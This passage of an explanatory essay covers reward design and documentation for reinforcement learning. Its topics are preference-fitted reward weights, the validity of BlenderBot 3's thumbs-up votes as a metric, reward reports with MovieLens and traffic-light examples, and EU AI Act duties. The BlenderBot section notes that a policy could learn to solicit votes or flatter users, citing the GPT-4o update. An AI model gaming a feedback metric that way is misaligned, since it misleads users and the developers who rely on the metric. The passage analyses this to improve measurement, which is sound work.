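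This made a large difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Both methods learned from 1,429 pairs of runs ranked by lap time. The new method gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, while cross-entropy gave it 0.5. The new method's policy averaged 271 seconds a lap, and cross-entropy's averaged 278. On the landing task, the new method's policy reached the pad in 70% of attempts and cross-entropy's in 50%, but that difference could easily be chance.

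Ignoring badly wrong pairs helps if they are mistakes. The researchers proved that, in an idealised limit, wrong labels don't change the best reward as long as each comparison is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. But if 30% of passengers consistently want gentler driving than the rest, the software can't distinguish their answers from a 30% error rate. A designer who pools everyone's comparisons could lose that group's preferences without noticing, so they should check the coefficient for each group separately.

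Matching stated preferences doesn't make a reward acceptable either. When the researchers collected preferences for aggressive racing, both methods learned a collision weight of almost zero. That weight matched the preferences, and it does no harm in a racing game.

Once software has fitted the weights to a set of comparisons, a high coefficient on those comparisons is little evidence that the weights will fit other comparisons. The designer needs to keep some pairs back for testing, preferably from situations that the fitted pairs didn't cover.

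### Whether a metric measures what its name says

A reward can agree with people's rankings in testing and still contain a metric that measures something other than its name suggests. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. The construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, and the measure is something observable that stands for it, such as questionnaire answers. To judge validity, researchers ask whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and whether unrelated things can change it.

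BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, let users give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Meta planned to use the votes in later training. Gilbert and colleagues list the votes among the system's performance metrics and give some figures on how people used them. A designer might want to call the share of messages with a thumbs up "user satisfaction".

Few messages received votes. Users gave a thumbs up to only 4% of messages from the largest version and flagged about 1% as off topic. They may vote only when a reply is unusually good or bad, in which case the votes are weak evidence about ordinary replies. After a thumbs down, users could choose spam, off topic, rude, nonsensical, or "other". A reply that was accurate and polite but unnatural would have to go under "other".

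Agreement with another measure is better. Meta showed a sample of conversations to paid crowdworkers, who agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The votes therefore carry information about quality, at least for messages that attract a vote. But the two groups often disagreed about what was wrong. With a smaller version of the chatbot, crowdworkers complained more often that it was off topic, while users complained more often that it was rude.

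The greatest weakness of the thumbs-up rate is that it can change when user satisfaction doesn't. Suppose two versions each please users with half of their messages. Pleased users vote 8% of the time with the first version and 12% of the time with the second, because the second keeps asking for feedback. The first then gets a thumbs up on 4% of its messages and the second on 6%. A policy trained on this rate would learn to ask for votes.

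Flattery can also raise the votes, as the GPT-4o update suggested, and the crowdworkers can't rule this out because they may enjoy flattery as much as users do. The designer would need a measure that flattery doesn't affect, such as the factual accuracy of a sample of popular messages. Until then, "share of messages with a thumbs up" is a safer name for the metric than "user satisfaction", because people are less likely to assume that a thumbs up means the user was satisfied.

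### What a reward report records

A test is useful to other people only if they know exactly what the designer tested. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers, and only one fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. They had to get the missing details from the authors. Any of these details can change which policy is best, as the traffic controller's unstated collision penalty shows. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also have more faults in their rewards, though they haven't tested this. They expect writing everything down would help designers notice problems.

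The reward report proposed by Gilbert and colleagues has six parts and about two dozen entries. These bear most directly on the choice of metrics:

| Entry | What designers write down |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Each metric in the reward, the criteria for choosing it and the source of those criteria; any metrics used for tuning |
| Reward details | How they built the reward and decided on the scale of each term |
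| Measurement details | How they measure each quantity, when the measurement is valid and what could bias it |
| Oversight metrics | What else needs monitoring, and why it isn't in the reward |
| Performance standards | The standards the system must meet, and who set them |
| Schedule and triggers | When they will revisit the document, and which events require an earlier review |
| Changelog | What changed, when and why |

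The changelog is the main difference from earlier documentation, such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that such a description isn't enough for a system that changes its surroundings. In Los Gatos, California, navigation apps sent so many drivers along the same shortcuts that the side streets became congested. Nobody could have measured that congestion before people used the apps, so a document that stopped at release would have missed it.

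### Where the example reports say their metrics came from

The four examples that Gilbert and colleagues published with their proposal show how hard the question about sources is to answer.

| System | Metrics | Stated reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Votes; classifiers for safety, sensitive topics and hostile users | "Existing papers" on the same chatbot, for the classifiers only |
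| MovieLens | Predicted rating and popularity | Unspecified evidence that the mixture improves user satisfaction |
| MuZero | Win rate, or the score in some games | Usual practice for game-playing systems |
| Traffic controller (hypothetical) | Speed, headway and a constant | Agreement among the stakeholders |

For BlenderBot 3, the entry on metrics describes how the votes work but gives no criteria for choosing them. It notes that existing papers on the chatbot treat the classifiers' results as performance metrics, which shows that the developers had used them before but not why. A partial answer appears under "reward details", which says the safety detector came ready-made from ParlAI, Meta's public code library for chatbots and a public repository by the template's categories. A reader would then want to know how the detector's creators defined "unsafe" and whether that definition suits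 a chatbot that talks to the public.

The entries are also inconsistent about what the reward is. One lists votes and classifiers as performance metrics, while another describes the reward as minimising safety risk and leaves out the votes. Users' ratings are listed again under oversight, but if votes help to train the chatbot, they are a weak independent check on it. The entry on measurement is blank, although the figures on votes appear later in the document.

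Some of this confusion comes from the system itself. Meta didn't market BlenderBot 3 as reinforcement learning. The example's writers worked with the system's developers but could not say how often Meta would retrain it or how it would weigh users' votes against paid workers' labels. Recording these gaps is useful because outsiders can then ask Meta about them.

The MovieLens report is much clearer about its formula, which gives predicted rating a weight of 0.9 and popularity, the number of ratings in the past ten days, a weight of 0.1. A film with 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.2 for popularity scores 0.875. A film with 0.90 for predicted rating and 1 for popularity scores 0.91, so it appears above the first despite its lower predicted rating.

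The justification is a one-sentence claim that empirical evidence shows the mixture improves user satisfaction. It includes no named study, no account of how satisfaction was measured, and no reason for giving popularity a weight of 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.2. The evidence may be good, but a reader can't check it or tell whether it would hold for a different group of users.

Popularity has a validity problem as well. People can rate only the films they come across, and the site decides which films they see first. A popular film moves up the list, so more people see it and some rate it, which makes it more popular. The report acknowledges that this probably biases the ratings, but it doesn't connect the bias to the popularity term.

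According to the entry on metrics, the site ranked films by predicted rating alone until version 4.0, which came out in November 2014. The changelog for that version lists a new interface, a choice of prediction models and a new source of film posters, but omits the one change to what the site was optimising, which was the addition of popularity to the reward.

The same report gives a good reason for another decision. MovieLens used to make new users rate 15 films before it recommended any. This took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of them gave up, so the researchers replaced the requirement with a quick choice between groups of films. A reader can see the problem, the evidence and the response, and could argue for a different solution.

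An entry for a reward metric could be just as specific without being long. This invented one is for a city that wants to reward its traffic lights for vehicle speed, based on the tests at the Manchester junction:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Average speed of approaching vehicles, as a share of the maximum |
| Source | Established practice: a published comparison of rewards at one simulated junction |
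| Evidence | Shorter waits than conventional control in light, medium and heavy traffic |
| Known gaps | No pedestrians in the simulation; no test at other junctions |
| Preference check | Keeping a side street on red lowers the reward, provided the sensors can see the whole queue |
| Oversight | Pedestrians' waiting times and the longest wait of any driver |
| Trigger | The traffic office reviews the reward if pedestrians wait more than 90 seconds on average |

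An engineer who read the entry on the preference check would find out how far the sensors reach. If the sensors detect only the first ten cars, the policy gets no extra penalty for a longer queue.

Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository where others can contribute reports. The published examples don't show that developers have taken up the idea, because Gilbert and colleagues compiled them, mostly from papers and public documents, and the traffic example describes a deployment that never happened. A company that wrote its own report would know more about its reasons, but it would also have more to lose by admitting that a weight was a guess.

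### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV. It must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", the reasons for the main design choices, and why the performance metrics suit the system. The provider must also describe relevant changes made during the system's lifetime.

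High-risk uses include safety components in road traffic management, so a European version of the Route 24 controller might have to comply, but a film recommender like MovieLens normally wouldn't. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as traffic management, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

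Annex XI has a similar requirement for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

A provider could meet these requirements and still disclose less than a good reward report would. The annexes require reasons but not the source of each criterion, so a provider might be able to cite "user satisfaction" without the study behind it, which a reviewer would want to see. The documentation also goes to regulators, and the provider doesn't have to publish it. Residents who wanted to know why lorries had started using their street would have to rely on an official having requested and read it.
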